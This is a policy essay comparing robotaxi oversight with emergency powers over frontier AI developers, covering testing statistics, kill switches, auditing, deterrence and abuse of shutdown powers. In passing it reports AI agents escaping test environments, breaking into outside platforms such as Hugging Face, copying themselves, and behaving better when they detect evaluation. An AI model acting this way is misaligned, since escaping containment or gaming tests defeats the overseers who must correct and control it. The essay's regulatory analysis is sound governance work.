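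Limits on autonomy are hard to enforce. A developer can add an approval button to its own app, but a business customer may write a program that runs the model in a loop and approves every step automatically. Even when a person does the approving, someone who has to approve hundreds of steps an hour will soon stop reading them.

The limits that disrupt users least tend to be the hardest to verify. Anyone can check whether a chatbot still runs code, but only OpenAI can tell whether one of its experimental agents can reach the internet. The California DMV doesn't have this problem with Waymo, because other drivers can see a driverless car on the freeway.

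Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on development as well as deployment. They are probably right, but to check internal use, someone would need to be in the building or have direct access to the company's records. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent independent examiners inside the companies, like those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. A signed statement that a test environment is secure wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI had validated its own environment before the agents escaped.

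### How much testing would justify lifting a limit

In one respect, a frontier developer could prove a fix more easily than a robotaxi company can. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tasks without a failure, a regulator can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

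A developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. It could do many of these at once and might finish in days. Cruise would have needed about 30 million clean miles on the road to show that its pullover fault would cause a serious injury less than once every 10 million miles.

However, the tests have to resemble real use. Unlike a car, a model might behave better when it detects that a regulator is testing it, and results from one setup may be a poor guide to another. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues more generally that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing.

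A regulator could deal with some of this uncertainty by lifting limits in stages. It might first allow an agent back onto a short list of websites, with full logging, and extend the list if nothing went wrong. Waymo's plan to test on freeways with a specialist on board is a similar step. The regulator would also have to be willing to put the limit back, which gets harder once customers depend on the restored feature.

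### When the first serious failure is a catastrophe

Most robotaxi crashes are minor, so NHTSA and the DMV have had many chances to learn from them and find problems before serious harm occurred. They could also restrict a fleet after a severe crash to prevent another.

Robotaxi-style powers may not work for the worst AI failures. If a model helped someone build and release a biological weapon, shutting the model down afterwards wouldn't undo the release. If agents copied themselves to computers around the world, there might be no single system to shut down. The regulator could still punish the developer and warn others, but it would have lost its chance to correct the fault before the catastrophe.

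A supporter of post-incident powers could reply that there are warning signs with AI too. Newsom's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, exposed weak monitoring and isolation without killing anyone.

These near misses are valuable, but they are weak evidence of how likely the worst outcome is. California says OpenAI has admitted about 80 losses of control, none of them catastrophic. Under the same 3/*n* rule, that record is consistent with a catastrophe risk of almost 4% per incident. The true risk may be thousands of times lower, but the calculation assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, and future models will be more capable.

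Some requirements have to apply before anything goes wrong. Robotaxis need testing miles and a safety case before the DMV lets them carry the public. A kill switch for frontier AI would, by itself, copy the DMV's emergency power without the checks that make emergencies less likely. California's recommended baseline standards and shutdown demonstrations would fill part of that gap, as would a rule requiring companies to monitor every test of a model with advanced hacking abilities.

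Emergency powers need preparation. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. NHTSA's crash order suggests an answer to the first question, because it relies on visible events. An AI law could likewise let an official impose a temporary limit, without having to predict a catastrophe, when an agent enters an outside system without permission, when model weights leave the company, or when a required monitor stops working.

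### Models and companies beyond an order's reach

An order to shut down a hosted model could take effect within hours if the developer's controls work. Sudden withdrawal could still hurt people if a hospital or a bank had built something important on the model, so reverting to an earlier version would often be safer than a full shutdown. For models with published weights, the regulator's best chance to intervene is before release.

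A regulator may not know that there is anything to restrict inside a laboratory, where no customers are watching and an experimental model may never have a public name. California's advisers recommend extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, and making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Both would help, but computing totals would not show whether an agent had done something unexpected, such as leaving a strange note on a server.

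Developers could also move. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analyzed a proposed ballot measure for a California AI Safety Commission, which would regulate companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state. A company could avoid the commission by doing its research elsewhere. Moving would be expensive, and California could still set conditions on what the company sells to Californians, but the state could no longer regulate its experiments. A federal power would still apply if a company moved to another state. It could also keep a foreign company's hosted model off the American market, but it couldn't stop that company from training or testing in its own country.

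A regulator with authority over a model still needs people who can judge whether the developer has fixed it, and even the EU's AI Office has few of them. Outside auditors could help, but they need developers' cooperation. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would reduce that pressure but wouldn't increase the number of experts.

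Companies compete with regulators for the same people. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others discloses that one of its writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Three people are too small a sample to describe the job market, but an agency that needs a dozen specialists could lose much of its capacity if two leave.

These problems are a stronger argument against relying on restrictions alone than against having them at all. The most widely used American models are hosted, and their developers have offices, bank accounts and customers that a government can reach. A power that worked only on those companies would still have covered the Hugging Face tests, if the law extended to internal use.

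### What the threat would do beforehand

The threat of a suspension can be enough to change what a company does. A 30-day shutdown of all of Anthropic's services would cost about $5.5 billion in revenue, at $185 million a day. Even a 1% chance of that shutdown is an expected loss of about $55 million, or 55 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A company facing that risk would have good reason to spend several million dollars isolating its tests.

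The threat has to be believable, though. If the fault were in an unreleased model, an official would hesitate to switch off a product that millions of people use, and the company would know that. In 2023 the DMV began by negotiating with Cruise, even though Cruise's service was far smaller. An official might actually impose a milder limit, so it could be the better deterrent. A limit that affected 5% of Anthropic's revenue for a month would cost the company about $280 million.

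It could also make companies more secretive. If reporting an escaped agent might get a profitable feature shut down, managers would have a reason to describe the escape as harmless. Regulators would need separate, large penalties for concealment, and they should probably treat a company that reports early more leniently than one that reports only after a journalist calls. Another problem is that pausing OpenAI's tests costs little immediate revenue. The threat would come from the delay, which matters a lot to a company racing its competitors.

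### Licensing, auditing and the case against both

Some supporters of stronger regulation want the government to act before models are released. Microsoft says government testing should be mandatory for the most advanced models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would sort models into hazard levels, as the government already does with nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and require stronger safeguards at higher levels. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocacy groups in asking the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

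The best argument for licensing frontier developers is that the first disaster might be too large to learn from. A license would also give the regulator something to suspend, and the company a reason to answer questions fully. But an approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and if a regulator approved a flawed test environment, the company could cite that approval after an incident.

Supporters of disclosure and audits think governments should find out more before they decide which safeguards to require. The three state laws covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) take roughly this approach. The report describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and recommends that California go further by strengthening its system for evaluating models, making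 sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for recursive self-improvement.

That approach is sensible while nobody knows which rules work best, and it is compatible with a narrow power to impose temporary limits after an incident. The uncertainty is a stronger reason to avoid detailed permanent rules than to avoid such limits. Once an agent has broken into another company, the regulator has some evidence about the safeguards of the agent's developer. It can require better isolation at that developer without deciding how every other company should train its models.

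Critics of both approaches worry about what the public would lose. A restriction on a model could delay medical research, interrupt people's work or leave software defenders without a useful tool, and officials tend to get more blame for visible accidents than for benefits that never arrive. In *California's AI Contradiction*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objected that an earlier Newsom order imposed stringent standards without a solid analytical foundation. A regulator could partly answer this concern by estimating what users would lose each time it extends a limit.

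Strict rules could also protect the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can pay auditors and handle months of paperwork more easily than a new competitor can, so support from a company as large as Microsoft shouldn't settle the question. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by giving smaller developers lighter duties. Temporary restrictions after an incident might help competitors, because the restrictions would apply to the company whose model had failed. The risk of protecting large companies is greater if every new developer needs approval before releasing anything.

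The most serious objection is that officials could abuse a shutdown power for political reasons. Chatbots answer political questions for millions of people, whereas a robotaxi permit gives officials little control over what people read or say. A government could call an inconvenient model dangerous shortly before an election. Lieu's test of capability would give officials considerable discretion to do so, and the evidence might be secret for legitimate security reasons. A stronger power would increase the risk of abuse even if it also made the public safer.

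Court review, as in the Senate draft, would help, but it might come too late if the order took effect first. A better law would allow orders only over specific conduct, such as entering another company's systems, and not over opinions the model expresses. It would require written reasons, and a restriction would expire after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it. Lawmakers should not copy the DMV here, because its restriction on Waymo has no end date and its own officers hear the first appeal of an emergency suspension. Such an arrangement may be tolerable for freeway access, but it would give one agency too much control over a technology that people use to get information.
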